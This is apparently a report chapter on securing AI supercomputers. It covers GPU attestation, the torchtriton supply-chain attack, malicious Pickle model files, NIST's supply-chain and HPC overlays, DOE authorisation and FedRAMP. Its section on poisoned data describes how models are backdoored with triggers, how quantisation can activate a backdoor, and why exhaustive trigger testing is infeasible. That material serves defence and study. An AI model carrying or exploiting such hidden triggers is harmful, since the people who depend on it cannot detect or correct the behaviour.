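Each GPU has a secret fixed in its hardware and a certificate that leads back to NVIDIA. It combines the secret with hashes of its firmware to produce a signing key. A hash is a short code that changes completely if even one character of the original changes. The GPU uses the key to sign a report containing 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.

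A separate program, the verifier, first checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA. It then checks the report's signature and compares the hashes with the values expected for approved firmware. If everything matches, the user can allow the GPU to start work.

This would catch a fake GPU or one with altered firmware, but it would miss an undiscovered flaw in approved firmware. It might also miss a Trojan in the chip, since the report measures firmware and settings, not the circuits. The procedure depends on NVIDIA's keys, and well-funded attackers with physical access may find ways around it. A GPU's report covers only that GPU, so the server's BMC needs a separate check.

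The gaps matter because tampering at this level can affect the model itself. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration by NVIDIA and Eclypsium in which compromised infrastructure could alter a model's reasoning while traditional security tools detected nothing. Eclypsium sells tools for detecting this type of compromise, so an independent test would be useful.

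### Scientific software and containers

In late 2022, some people who installed a test version of PyTorch, one of the most widely used AI frameworks, also installed malware. PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton, which its developers distributed from their own site. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, and the standard installer gave priority to that copy. According to Smith and Ingram, it collected usernames, network addresses and files from the user's home directory, then sent them to the attacker. On a supercomputer, those files might include SSH keys like the ones stolen from Fugaku.

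The users had done nothing unusual, and the package name was correct. A laboratory can reduce the risk by keeping an approved copy of each package and checking downloads against a known hash. This would have stopped the false torchtriton, but it would not help if an attacker got into the developers' own systems. In 2024, researchers reported mistakes in the build process of TensorFlow, another AI framework, that could have let an attacker publish a malicious release under TensorFlow's real name. The hash of a downloaded copy would have matched because the official release itself would have been malicious.

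A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components. It is most useful after someone discovers a flaw in one of them. A centre that runs rminer, which has 150 dependencies, could then search the list for the affected component. Without the list, it might have to inspect every installation. NIST recommends that the producer sign the list so that others can tell if anyone changes it. There are also bills of materials for hardware.

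An SBOM lists components but does not show whether they are safe. A list of names alone would have looked normal with the false torchtriton on it, though one with suppliers and hashes might have revealed the substitution. NIST warns that having SBOMs is no reason for organisations to neglect their existing work on vulnerabilities and suppliers. An organisation that can't analyse the lists and act on them will probably gain little from them.

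Many researchers bring their software to a supercomputer in a container, a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs. This makes it easier to run the same program on different machines, but it also preserves the libraries as they were when someone built the container. A container built with the false torchtriton would have kept it even after the public copy was gone. Laboratories can scan containers for known flaws and accept only signed ones. However, scanners are less effective against new malicious code, and a signature proves only who built the container, not that the builder knew what was inside.

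### Model files

Opening a malicious model file can run an attacker's program before the user has asked the model anything. The danger comes from the file format, since model weights are only numbers. PyTorch models have often used Pickle, a Python format that can include instructions for the computer to carry out as it loads the file.

In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. Some used Pickle, a file format that can contain executable code. Hugging Face added protections, but researchers were still finding malicious Pickle files there a year later. Smith and Ingram blame a shortage of alternative formats and a community that cares more about performance than security. The shortage is a less convincing explanation now that safetensors, a format that stores a model's weights without executable code, has become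 common.

Safer software does not always remove the problem. Keras, a library for building neural networks, introduced a "safe mode" that blocks hidden code in model files. But to remain compatible with old models, it still loaded files from earlier versions without this protection, so an attacker could bypass safe mode by supplying a file in the older format.

Smith and Ingram advise organisations to check a model's hash or signature, scan it for malicious code, turn on safe loading and try it first on an isolated computer. These precautions work fairly well against malware in the file, but are much less effective when the harmful part is in the model's weights.

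### Poisoned data and hidden behaviour

A model learns from its training data, so anyone who can change the data may be able to change the model. This is called data poisoning. In a 2017 experiment, Gu and colleagues put a small yellow square on pictures of stop signs, labelled the pictures as speed limit signs, and added them to a training set. The trained model recognised ordinary stop signs correctly but mistook those with the square for speed limit signs. The square is called a trigger, and the hidden behaviour is a backdoor.

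Later research found other ways to get the same result. Jha and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could create a backdoor by changing only the labels on training pictures. Others have edited the weights of a finished model, and one team did this to make a face-recognition system fail only for particular people. A laboratory that generates its own simulations is less exposed than one that downloads data, but the software that prepares the data can also introduce errors. Smith and Ingram point out that changing how a program scales its numbers could bias everything a model learns from them.

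The main defence for training data is a record of where each dataset came from, who changed it and when. With good records, a laboratory can exclude a source it distrusts, or find which models it must retrain after discovering a problem. The records cannot show that the original source was honest. That is harder to check for large language models because they are trained on huge amounts of public text that nobody has read in full.

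The alternative is to test the finished model. Testers can try inputs that might act as triggers, look for unusual patterns in the weights, or have specialists attack the model (red-teaming). Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because a model with one is designed to do well on them.

Testers also cannot try every possible trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, possible sequences, and testing a billion of them every second would take more than 3,000 years. Testers have to guess what an attacker might have chosen or look for indirect signs, so finding nothing does not prove that the model has no trigger.

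A model can also change after testing. Laboratories often quantise models, which means storing each number less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Smith and Ingram cite several studies in which this rounding activated a backdoor, so that a model that had behaved normally became harmful once it was quantised. Testers therefore need to examine the version that people will use.

### NIST's method and the supply chain controls

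No laboratory can run all of these checks on every component. SP 800-161 describes a four-step method for choosing among them, which an organisation repeats for as long as it uses a system.

A laboratory first frames the risk by deciding what the system is for and how much risk is tolerable. It then assesses which components matter most, what could go wrong with them and how bad that would be. Next, it responds by choosing controls. Finally, it monitors whether the controls work and whether anything has changed, such as a supplier's ownership. For a new supercomputer, the laboratory might identify the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) as critical because they can control every node. It might respond by requiring signed firmware and a separate network, then monitor announcements of new BMC flaws.

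Leaders set a strategy for managing supply chain risk across the whole organisation, managers adapt it to particular missions, and the people responsible for a system write a plan for that system. NIST says the aim is to manage risk, not to eliminate it.

SP 800-161 draws its controls from 20 families in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, including access control and contingency planning. One family, supply chain risk management (SR), deals specifically with suppliers and the components they provide. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, gives the text of the SR family's 27 controls and enhancements (optional additions to a control) in *Supply Chain Risk Management*. The document also shows which of them FedRAMP includes in its baselines, which run from Class B to Class D, the strictest.

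| Control | What the organisation must do | FedRAMP classes |
|---|---|---|
| SR-1 | Write a supply chain policy and procedures | B, C, D |
| SR-2 | Plan for risks from design to disposal | B, C, D |
| SR-3 | Find and fix weaknesses in the supply chain | B, C, D |
| SR-4 | Record where systems, components and data came from | None |
| SR-5 | Use buying methods that reduce risk | B, C, D |
| SR-6 | Review suppliers and their products | C, D |
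| SR-7 | Protect information about the supply chain | None |
| SR-8 | Agree with suppliers on when they must report a compromise | B, C, D |
| SR-9 | Protect systems against tampering | D |
| SR-10 | Inspect systems or components for tampering | B, C, D |
| SR-11 | Keep out and report counterfeits | B, C, D |
| SR-12 | Dispose of components and data safely | B, C, D |

SP 800-161 adds a thirteenth control, an inventory of suppliers that records how critical each one is.

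Thirteen of the 27 items are in none of FedRAMP's baselines. The most surprising omission is the provenance control, SR-4, because provenance is one of the few checks available for training data. An organisation can still choose to add the control. The baselines also omit the enhancement that requires main contractors to pass controls on to their subcontractors, although SP 800-161 recommends this.

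Many of the controls also contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. In SR-10, for example, the organisation decides which components to inspect and when. This flexibility makes sense because a weapons laboratory and a small cloud company need different inspections, but it also means that two organisations can both meet SR-10 while doing very different amounts of work.

AI models are hard to fit into this system, whose example risks mostly concern ordinary hardware and software. More specialised guides exist, but *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates three of the best known, from MITRE, NIST and OWASP, as only partly covering the AI supply chain. It rates Cisco's own framework as covering it fully, so the comparison is not neutral.

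### The rise and withdrawal of supplier attestation

For a few years, the US government tried to put more of the burden on software companies. Under memorandum M-22-18, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2022, agencies had to obtain a statement from the producer of certain software products, before using them, that it followed secure development practices. Producers normally used a common form written by CISA. This statement is also called an attestation, but it is a company's promise, unrelated to the cryptographic reports that GPUs produce.

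The policy began to weaken before it ended. The Biden administration had planned to write the form into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchases. The Trump administration dropped that plan, which many in the industry took as a sign that it disliked the form, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew M-22-18 and a companion memorandum, M-23-16. In the new memorandum, M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB's director, Vought (2026), calls the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argues that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and develop security policies that match their own risks. They may continue to use the form, and may require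 suppliers to provide an SBOM on request, but neither is compulsory.

There is a reasonable case for making attestation mandatory. A single form gives every agency the same minimum assurance, including small agencies without the staff to question suppliers themselves. It saves companies from answering a different questionnaire for each customer. A company that has to sign a statement may discover it isn't doing what the statement describes, and can face legal trouble if it lies. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that the new, ad hoc approach will create more uncertainty for companies that sell software to the government.

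The old rule had created uncertainty too, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A more basic objection is that suppliers were vouching for themselves. The form described how a company developed software, but it could not show that a particular product was free of flaws, and even a careful company can make a mistake that lasts 18 years. Attestation would also have covered only part of the software on a research machine, because much of it comes from scientists and volunteers who don't sell to the government.

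The attacks on and flaws in AMI's, Supermicro's and PyTorch's products partly support both sides. OMB was right that hardware needed more attention. But M-26-05 removed a requirement for software and, for hardware, only refers agencies to a voluntary framework for bills of materials. A better compromise might have been to keep the form for the most critical products and have someone independent check a sample of the answers. Much now depends on whether each agency has the expertise to design something better.

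### Running an open-weight model from a public repository

Suppose a laboratory wants to run a language model on its supercomputer to help chemists write simulation code. It chooses an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download its 70 billion weights, and finds it in a public repository.

Staff would start by checking that the account that posted the file belongs to the developer and comparing the file's hash with one published on the developer's own website. If the hashes match, the laboratory has an exact copy of what the developer released, which rules out a corrupted download or an impostor's version. A match would not reveal an attack on the developer before the release, or a dishonest developer.

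Staff would then check the model's file format. A safetensors file should not be able to run code as it loads, but a Pickle file can, so the laboratory should convert or reject it. Some models also come with separate programs that users have to run, which staff need to review like any other software. Staff can then load the model on an isolated node with no internet connection and watch for unexpected activity. After these checks, they can be fairly confident that the download does not contain ordinary malware.

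It is much harder to find out what data the model was trained on. The developer may publish a bill of materials listing the model's datasets, software and any earlier model it was based on. The laboratory can check whether the list is signed and plausible, but it cannot reconstruct a complete list of training data from the model's 70 billion parameters. Researchers have developed tests for whether a model was trained on a particular document, but these help mainly when the laboratory already suspects a specific source.

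The next step is to test the model's behaviour. Chemists can give it problems with known answers, and security staff can try likely triggers, such as the names of sensitive projects. If the laboratory plans to quantise the model, it should run the tests again afterwards. Going from 32 bits per number to 8 would shrink the weights from about 280 gigabytes to 70, but the developer may never have tested the resulting model. Good results would show that the model is useful and behaved well on those inputs, but they could not rule out a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

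Because that doubt will remain, the laboratory should limit what the model can do. Smith and Ingram recommend restricting automation in AI agents, since a model with terminal access can run harmful code as well as write it. The chemists' model could suggest code for a person to review, but have no permission to submit jobs or read other projects' files. The laboratory should also record the hash of the version it approved. Any update from the developer, however small, will change the hash, and the laboratory will have to repeat the tests.

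## What security rules are written for supercomputers?

In May 2026, NIST published Special Publication 800-234, an overlay that adapts its moderate security baseline to supercomputers. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adjust 60 controls from NIST's catalogue in the overlay, adding guidance, an explanation or both to each. Performance shaped many of their choices, and NIST's release notice, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), calls it "a fundamental requirement" of these machines.

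Seventeen people wrote the overlay. Two work at NIST and six at DOE laboratories (Argonne, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia). The rest come from the Department of Defense, NASA, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Ohio Supercomputer Center and the universities of Arkansas and Florida. Ian Czarnezki, the Arkansas member, praised NIST for bringing the specialists together, according to the University of Arkansas' *Czarnezki Helps Develop Security Guidance for High-Performance Computing Systems*. Guo (2024), who leads the group, noted in an earlier talk that supercomputing centres often work in isolation and consider some security information too sensitive to publish.

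The group's members know which security rules for office computers would bring a supercomputer to a halt. But they also come from the organisations that will use the rules they wrote, and none of the 17 works for a company that builds supercomputers.

NIST released a draft on 1 May 2025 and took comments until 4 August, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*. The draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), goes through the adjustments one by one. The final version has the same baseline and the same number of adjusted controls, but NIST may have changed individual passages, so the details of particular controls given here describe the draft. The draft contains the 287 controls in the moderate baseline plus a limit on how many sessions a user can have open at once, for a total of 288. The 228 it leaves unadjusted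 apply to a supercomputer just as they would to an office system.

### Why office rules fail

The moderate baseline requires a system to show a legal notice when someone logs in. On an office computer, the user can dismiss it with one click. On a supercomputer, the notice can end up in a job's output, and the researcher then has to remove it. Guo and colleagues therefore let centres show the notice in the entry zone and omit it from the other three zones.

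Other security rules written for office computers do more damage. A compute node can look idle while it waits for another node to finish, so a rule that logs out idle users could leave the whole job hanging. Office tools that scan a network to list its equipment can slow a supercomputer down and produce an inaccurate list.

The draft deals with this mainly by giving each zone its own rules. Users can reach only the compute nodes the scheduler assigns to them. They can open their files from those nodes but cannot log in to the storage servers. Permission to enter one zone does not automatically grant access to another. A centre can then set stricter rules where an intruder could do the most harm and looser ones where speed matters most.

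Guo and colleagues also regard two controls as largely irrelevant to supercomputers, one on equipment such as meeting-room cameras and the other on mobile code (programs that a website or document sends to run on the user's own computer). The judgement about mobile code is questionable, because the access zone often includes web portals, which commonly send such code to users' browsers.

### One login and long sessions

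Everyone needs multi-factor authentication to log in to the machine. After that, users can connect between nodes without a second factor unless they change identity, for instance by switching from an ordinary account to an administrator's. A centre may also ask for a second factor at the border of each zone. Federal employees often log in with a government smart card, but many outside researchers don't have one, so Guo and colleagues suggest that centres accept other second factors from them.

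These rules would have stopped the simplest form of the 2020 attacks, in which a copied key was enough to log in. They do much less against someone already inside the system. An intruder who takes over an open session doesn't need to log in, and one who enters through a public web page, as at Fugaku, may never have to pass the login check. A privilege escalation flaw such as Copy Fail also lets an attacker get around the rule on changing identity by becoming root without logging in as root.

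Office systems usually make people log in again after a set time. Researchers may spend many hours debugging a program or transferring files, and a forced login would interrupt them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that centres often set the time limit "to infinity". They suggest compensating controls, which are substitutes for a safeguard that a centre cannot apply as written, such as a screen lock on the user's own computer. They also recommend teaching people to use programs such as tmux, which keep work running after the user disconnects, so that the centre can close idle sessions without interrupting that work.

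A session that stays open indefinitely gives an intruder more time to find and use it. The screen lock is a weak substitute because the centre often has no control over a visiting researcher's laptop. tmux is better because it largely removes the conflict between long jobs and short sessions, but it only works if users learn another tool.

Administrators still have to log in again at normal intervals. Those with root access should use an ordinary account for research jobs, so that a mistake or an infected program does not run with full control of the machine.

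### Unencrypted traffic and copied data flows

Nodes that train a model together exchange data constantly, and encrypting all of it could slow them down. Guo and colleagues write that encryption inside the machine "may not be practical at this time" and suggest that centres carry this traffic on private networks that outsiders cannot reach. Traffic from outside the machine still needs encryption, even if it comes from the laboratory's own office network.

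A private network protects against eavesdroppers on the internet, but an intruder who has reached the internal network could still read training data, or parts of a model, as they pass between nodes. The draft leaves open the possibility that better hardware and software will make encryption feasible. Guo sounded more optimistic at a conference in Washington, where he said that efficient encryption could improve security without hurting performance, according to GovCIO Media's *AWS Summit*. That may already be true for some connections, but the draft's position on traffic between nodes is more cautious.

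Firewalls also slow large transfers from outside, so a centre may inspect a copy of the data while the original continues at full speed.

Inspecting a copy of network traffic can reveal an attack but often cannot stop it. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, a thief could send them out in about 11 seconds, probably before anyone had read the alert. The transfer might not even trigger an alert, because research centres routinely send out large files.

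### Logs and scans

A job on 1,000 nodes can record the same event 1,000 times. Guo and colleagues advise centres to remove duplicates and then decide how much detail to keep in each zone, giving priority to the management zone, then the access zone, data storage and finally the computing zone. They warn that cutting records of administrators' actions may be riskier than cutting other entries. They also advise responding quickly when the central logging service fails, because some compute nodes have no disk to store their records in the meantime.

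The order makes sense because whoever controls the management zone can control everything else. But someone with a stolen account would read files in the storage zone and run programs in the computing zone, where the logs have the least detail. After the 2020 attack, the team at Bath could not tell whether the intruders had taken anything, which logs from those two zones might have shown.

Scanning involves similar compromises. Malware scanners work poorly on huge file systems, so Guo and colleagues prefer to check programs as they run. They also rely on scanners on users' own computers to catch malware before it arrives. Where many nodes are identical, scanning one for vulnerabilities may be enough. This should find a flaw that all the nodes share, but it would miss a change an intruder made to one of the others.

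### Users' programs, patches and backups

Guo and colleagues call a list of approved programs impractical where researchers write and compile their own software, because staff would have to update the list continuously. Centres can instead limit where researchers' programs run and what they can do. Users keep the programs in their own directories and run them without special privileges. Centres should keep these programs out of the management and storage zones and consider separating programs from different projects. Under the draft, centres should also clear each user's data from a GPU before the next user gets it.

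These limits mainly protect other users. The fake torchtriton package needed no special privileges to steal files from the home directory of whoever ran it, so it could have done the same on a machine that followed all of this advice. If such a program also exploited a Linux flaw to become root, the separation between projects could fail too.

The draft says less about patching. It notes that a long job may outlast a centre's deadline for installing a patch and that this "requires special handling", but it doesn't explain what that handling should be. It would have been little help to a centre that had eight days to deal with a Linux flaw in the spring of 2026.

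Guo and colleagues give priority to backing up configuration files, users' home directories and critical project data. Much of the remaining data is intermediate results that change often and have little lasting value, and centres should train users to copy their final results elsewhere promptly. If the whole machine fails, a centre may fall back on an agreement with a similar institution or on commercial cloud time. An attacker who deleted the temporary storage could still destroy weeks of work that nobody had copied.

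### How much speed to give up

If a control slowed every job on Lux by 5%, the machine would lose about 175,000 node-hours a year, as much as if it were offline for 18 days. Users would resent this, and some would look for ways around the control. A centre that applied the moderate baseline word for word might have to severely limit its machine or quietly ignore some of the rules. A better option is an overlay that staff can follow and that requires them to add another safeguard when they relax one.

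The overlay's main weakness is that it leaves so much to each centre. Many of the adjustments are permissions, with phrases such as "may be omitted" and "at the organization's discretion". One centre could require a second authentication factor and keep detailed logs in every zone, another could do neither, and both could say they followed the overlay. An assessor would have to judge whether the substitutes were good enough. Guo and colleagues recommend assessors who are familiar with supercomputers, but there are probably few of them.

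The draft sets few firm limits. For example, it says centres should check for unnecessary functions at least once a year, and suggests checking every quarter in the access and management zones. But it sets no maximum delay for an urgent patch and gives no figures for how much each control slows a machine. Without such figures, people outside a centre would struggle to tell whether an exception is necessary or just convenient.

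### One training job, from login to saved weights

Suppose a university researcher wants to train a model that predicts alloy properties. The job needs 200 nodes for five days, or 24,000 node-hours, on a machine that follows the draft by Guo and colleagues.

The researcher enters through a login node with a password and a code from a phone (control IA-2(2)). The legal notice appears here and need not appear again (AC-8). The training data comes in through the access zone, where the centre inspects a copy of the traffic (AC-4). The centre prefers its transfer system to portable drives and has an approval process for drives (AC-20(2)).

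Next, the researcher installs a training program in a personal directory. Nobody has to add it to an approved list (CM-7(5), CM-11), but it runs without special privileges (CM-7(2)). The scheduler picks 200 nodes, and the researcher's account gains access only to those nodes (AC-2). The centre has already cleared the previous user's data from the nodes' GPUs (SC-4).

During training, the nodes exchange data over a private network, probably without encryption (SC-8). The centre can treat these links as authorised internal connections (CA-9). The job keeps running after the researcher disconnects for the evening (SC-10), and no rule about idle users stops it (AC-2(5), AC-12). If a patch for a serious flaw arrives on the third day, staff must choose between leaving the nodes vulnerable for two more days and stopping a job that has already used thousands of node-hours (SI-2). The nodes may have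 no emergency power (PE-11), so a power cut could also stop the job. The researcher can then restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

When training ends, the program writes the weights to the storage zone through the file system, and the researcher never logs in to the storage servers (AC-2). The centre decides whether to encrypt the file by weighing the risk against the loss of speed (SC-28). Files in temporary "scratch" storage have no backup (CP-9). Backing up weights seems worthwhile, though, because even a 140-gigabyte file would fill only a tiny share of the storage system and would take a great deal of computing time to recreate.

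The integrity control (SI-7) also offers little protection. The draft applies it to the system's own software, firmware and information, but excludes software that users install and data that they manage. Training data and weights both fall into the excluded group. A centre could therefore follow every control on this route and still not notice that someone had altered the data or the weights.

### No special guidance on suppliers

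The moderate baseline includes 12 supply chain (SR) controls and enhancements. The draft by Guo and colleagues adds nothing to these, to the controls on acquiring systems and services, or to the control on assessing supply chain risk. They all still apply to supercomputers, but in the same general words as for any other system. The final version adjusts 60 controls, as the draft did, so NIST could have added SR guidance only by removing guidance from other controls. A large addition is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible. The gap is a little surprising, since Guo named supply chain security as a focus area in the talk that GovCIO Media covered.

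General wording may be enough for a buyer of office servers, who can choose among several manufacturers and rely on thousands of other customers to find and report faults in the same product. The buyer of a first-of-a-kind supercomputer has neither advantage. That buyer will also struggle to hide what a component is for, one of the buying methods under SR-5, when only a few companies can build the machine and the government has announced the order in a press release.

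Inspection (SR-10) is also harder because a new processor has no track record and there may be no older genuine part to compare it with. Scanning one node on behalf of many would be dangerous here, because two boards with the same part number can run identical software while one contains a counterfeit chip.

Suppliers do come up in a few other controls. Guo and colleagues warn that patches may depend on a vendor's schedule and that security alerts about supercomputers may not circulate widely, so operators should subscribe to the vendor's own channels. They also note that a centre can rarely afford a test system that matches its supercomputer's size or special hardware. The first full test of an update may therefore happen on the real machine.

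In practice, the buyer has to settle these matters in the contract, preferably before signing, while it still has bargaining power. The contract could require a list of components, reference hashes for the firmware, a deadline for reporting any compromise, and patches and spare parts for the whole life of the machine. Standard terms would most help a university that buys one supercomputer every six years or so, since it may not have the specialists that a large laboratory has to write its own.

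### What else the overlay leaves out

The overlay starts from the moderate baseline. A centre that thought the theft of its model weights would do severe harm might choose the high baseline instead, but it would have to work out most of the adjustments itself. Designs that might keep out a foreign state are stricter than the high baseline.

Guo and colleagues say that multi-tenancy, in which separate organisations share a machine and need protection from one another, may require a separate overlay, and they suggest that operators use theirs as the base. The lack of multi-tenancy rules in their overlay is a significant omission for a machine like Lux, where government projects share the hardware with paying companies and AMD's own development work. Clearing GPUs and separating projects would help, but competing companies may want stronger guarantees than two university groups do.

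Like NIST's other guidelines, the overlay doesn't apply to classified machines such as El Capitan without special approval. But people from all three weapons laboratories helped write it, so parts of it may reflect how those laboratories work.

The third omission is threats specific to AI. The overlay's abstract mentions protecting AI models, and several controls help protect them by keeping intruders out. But none of the draft's adjustments deals with poisoned training data, hidden triggers or malicious model files.

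### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST is working on a separate series of overlays for AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* acknowledges that the security of an AI system is "closely intertwined" with that of the computers it runs on. The series will cover generative AI (such as chatbots), predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

Progress has been slow. NIST first hoped to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it circulated only an outline of the first two volumes, an overview and the overlay for predictive AI. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to issue full drafts of both by the end of June and to finish the series in 2027, if resources allowed. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's official page, still listed no public draft when NIST updated it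 on 20 October. That update mainly announced the project's new name, which followed an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

The outline suggests that the series could fill some of the gaps. NIST's proposed controls include provenance (SR-4) and an enhancement against exfiltration (SC-7(10)), the unauthorised removal of data. The draft overlay for supercomputers contains neither. Another proposed control would restrict a model's inputs to trusted sources, which could make poisoning harder.

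However, the outline's two examples are predicting when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applicants. A laboratory that trains a large scientific model would probably get more from the volume for AI developers, but that is planned as the fourth of five. NIST is also revising its 2025 list of known attacks on AI, from which it is deriving the controls. The new draft, released on 9 November, concentrates on attacks against AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

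Both sets of overlays are written for organisations that already have the moderate baseline in place, so a laboratory could use them together, but it would have to reconcile them. For example, a control meant to prevent exfiltration is hard to apply on a network where the centre inspects only a copy of the traffic and lets the original through. Neither the draft for supercomputers nor the AI outline specifies which should take precedence. For now, a laboratory has to cover AI-specific threats with its own rules and with voluntary guides.

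### Whether anyone has to follow them

The overlay for supercomputers is a guideline that NIST wrote under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the main law on the security of federal computers. It is not binding by itself, but federal agencies must protect their systems with a suitable set of controls, and the overlay gives them a ready-made way to adapt the moderate set. Guo and colleagues state that agencies can also adapt the overlay further. Organisations outside government, including universities and private AI companies, may use it voluntarily.

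The AI overlays will be optional too. NIST says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. An agency could make either set compulsory for a particular machine by adopting it as policy or writing it into a contract, though at most DOE laboratories it would have to be in the contract.

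## How does a computer or an AI model get permission to operate?

A federal computer needs an authorisation to operate (ATO), which is a written acceptance of risk. For the computer to get one, people have to decide which controls that machine needs, check whether it has them and take responsibility for any that are missing.

### The six steps of authorisation

NIST describes the process in Special Publication 800-37, and DOE's cybersecurity programme follows it. After some preparation, there are six steps.

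The system's owner first categorises it by rating the harm that losing confidentiality, integrity or availability would each cause. Limited harm counts as low, serious harm as moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm as high. The highest of the three ratings normally applies to the whole system. A machine that holds only public climate data, but whose wrong answers could do serious harm, would therefore be rated moderate.

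The owner then starts with the baseline controls for that category and adjusts them where necessary, for instance with NIST's supercomputer overlay. A system security plan records the choices. A machine can also inherit controls from its surroundings, such as guards at the building's door.

In the third step, staff put the controls in place. In the fourth, assessors read the documents, interview staff and test whether the controls work. Any failures go on a list called a plan of action and milestones, with a date for fixing each one.

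In the fifth step, the authorising official reads all of this and decides whether the work justifies the remaining risk. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse. The last step, monitoring, continues as long as the system runs. If Oak Ridge wanted to allow patients' health records on Lux, for example, it would have to add the stricter controls, test them and ask the official whether the change needed a new authorisation.

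### Who signs, and what they answer for

The Department of Energy (2024) approved its main cybersecurity rules, Order 205.1D, on 30 April 2024. The order defines the authorising official as a senior federal official or executive who can formally assume "responsibility and accountability for operating an information system". Every authorising official must be a federal employee, so UT-Battelle's staff cannot accept the risk of operating Frontier on the government's behalf, though they can build its defences, write its security plan and appoint its security officer.

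The official answers to the head of their part of DOE for keeping the risk at an acceptable level and documenting it, but does not promise that nobody will break in. After a breach, investigators should be able to find out who knew about a weakness and who decided to accept it.

Officials need relevant training or experience, and must take a DOE course within 60 days of appointment and every year after that. These requirements are unlikely to make them experts on a machine with thousands of GPUs, so they depend heavily on the assessors and on the contractor whose work is under review.

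### DOE Order 205.1D and local decisions

One aim of the order is to delegate risk management "to the lowest appropriate level". The head of each major part of DOE, such as the Office of Science, decides how much risk is tolerable, names the authorising officials and can let them delegate further. DOE's chief information officer sets standards for these delegations and can cancel any that break them. At most laboratories, the order's requirements apply to the contractor through an attachment to its contract.

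Deciding locally makes sense because an official close to the laboratory knows which experiment a shutdown would ruin and which old server nobody uses. But the laboratories are increasingly connected, so an official at one site could accept a weakness that an intruder then uses to reach other sites through the American Science Cloud. The order partly addresses this by requiring written agreements covering connections between systems, quarterly updates to each list of risks, and a department-wide assessment that combines them. Headquarters may still see the combined risk only after local officials have accepted the individual ones.

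Authorising officials also settle conflicts between rules. Order 205.1D requires DOE systems to use login methods that resist phishing (tricking people into giving away their login details), stop accepting one-time codes, and log off remote users after 12 hours. The draft supercomputer overlay is looser. It lets centres choose other second factors for outside researchers and notes that some centres never end a session. A DOE centre could therefore follow the overlay and still break the order. The official can grant a waiver, which the department must record.

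The order is more helpful than the overlay for handling late patches. Each part of DOE sets its own deadlines for fixing flaws. If a long training job delays a patch past its deadline, the laboratory can add the flaw to its plan of action or cover it in a letter accepting the risk. Neither step makes the machine safer in the meantime, but both require someone to decide to allow the delay.

### Conditions, extensions and purchases

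An official can approve a system on condition that its owner fixes certain problems. Once they are fixed, the system gets an unrestricted authorisation for the rest of the original period. This suits a new supercomputer, which may be ready for useful work before every control is in place. The order says only that the owner should have enough time to meet the conditions, so a lenient official could let the owner delay the fixes.

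An owner can extend an existing authorisation by at most 365 days, and only for one of seven reasons. These include planning to dispose of the system, moving it to an authorised cloud service, replacing major components and contract problems that have delayed the security assessment. A heavy workload is not a permitted reason. A laboratory could use an extension to keep an old supercomputer running while it finished the replacement, but would have to keep the old machine's security documents up to date.

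The order also requires a supply chain risk programme that brings together purchasing, legal, cybersecurity and technical staff. Systems at all three impact levels must follow SP 800-161, NIST's supply chain guide. Staff must assess a supplier's own supply chain before buying, and review an independent auditor's report on the supplier's security controls. Contracts must leave DOE free to move to another supplier, which is easier to arrange for office software than for a supercomputer that only a few companies can build. The 2024 text is partly out of date because it tells staff to follow the two software attestation memoranda that OMB withdrew in January 2026.

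Before anyone may complete the purchase of a cloud service, an authorising official must review the service's federal approval from FedRAMP and grant an authorisation to operate or use the service.

### FedRAMP and its redesign

A laboratory that rents computing from a cloud company cannot easily inspect the company's data centres, and having every agency try would be wasteful. FedRAMP, which began in 2011, assesses a service once so that many agencies can use the results, but each agency still decides for itself whether to authorize the service. Approval does not guarantee security. In 2023, hackers stole Idaho National Laboratory's personnel data from a cloud system with federal approval.

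In early 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, and the federal chief information officer pressed for a faster approval process, and FedRAMP responded with a redesign called 20x. It relies more on evidence that software can check before a human reviewer sees it. The time to approve a service fell from more than a year to about five weeks, according to TechRadar's *The US Government is signing a whole load of cloud computing contracts*. However, the first phase of the pilot covered only low-impact services, which have fewer controls to check, so the comparison overstates how much faster the new process is.

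FedRAMP extended the changes in June 2026 with its Consolidated Rules. Certification classes A to D replace the labels low, moderate and high. A company can now seek certification directly from the programme as well as through an agency, according to FedRAMP (2026). Certified companies must report every quarter and may have as little as 15 minutes to give notice of some security incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* adds that they must supply more of their security information in machine-readable form.

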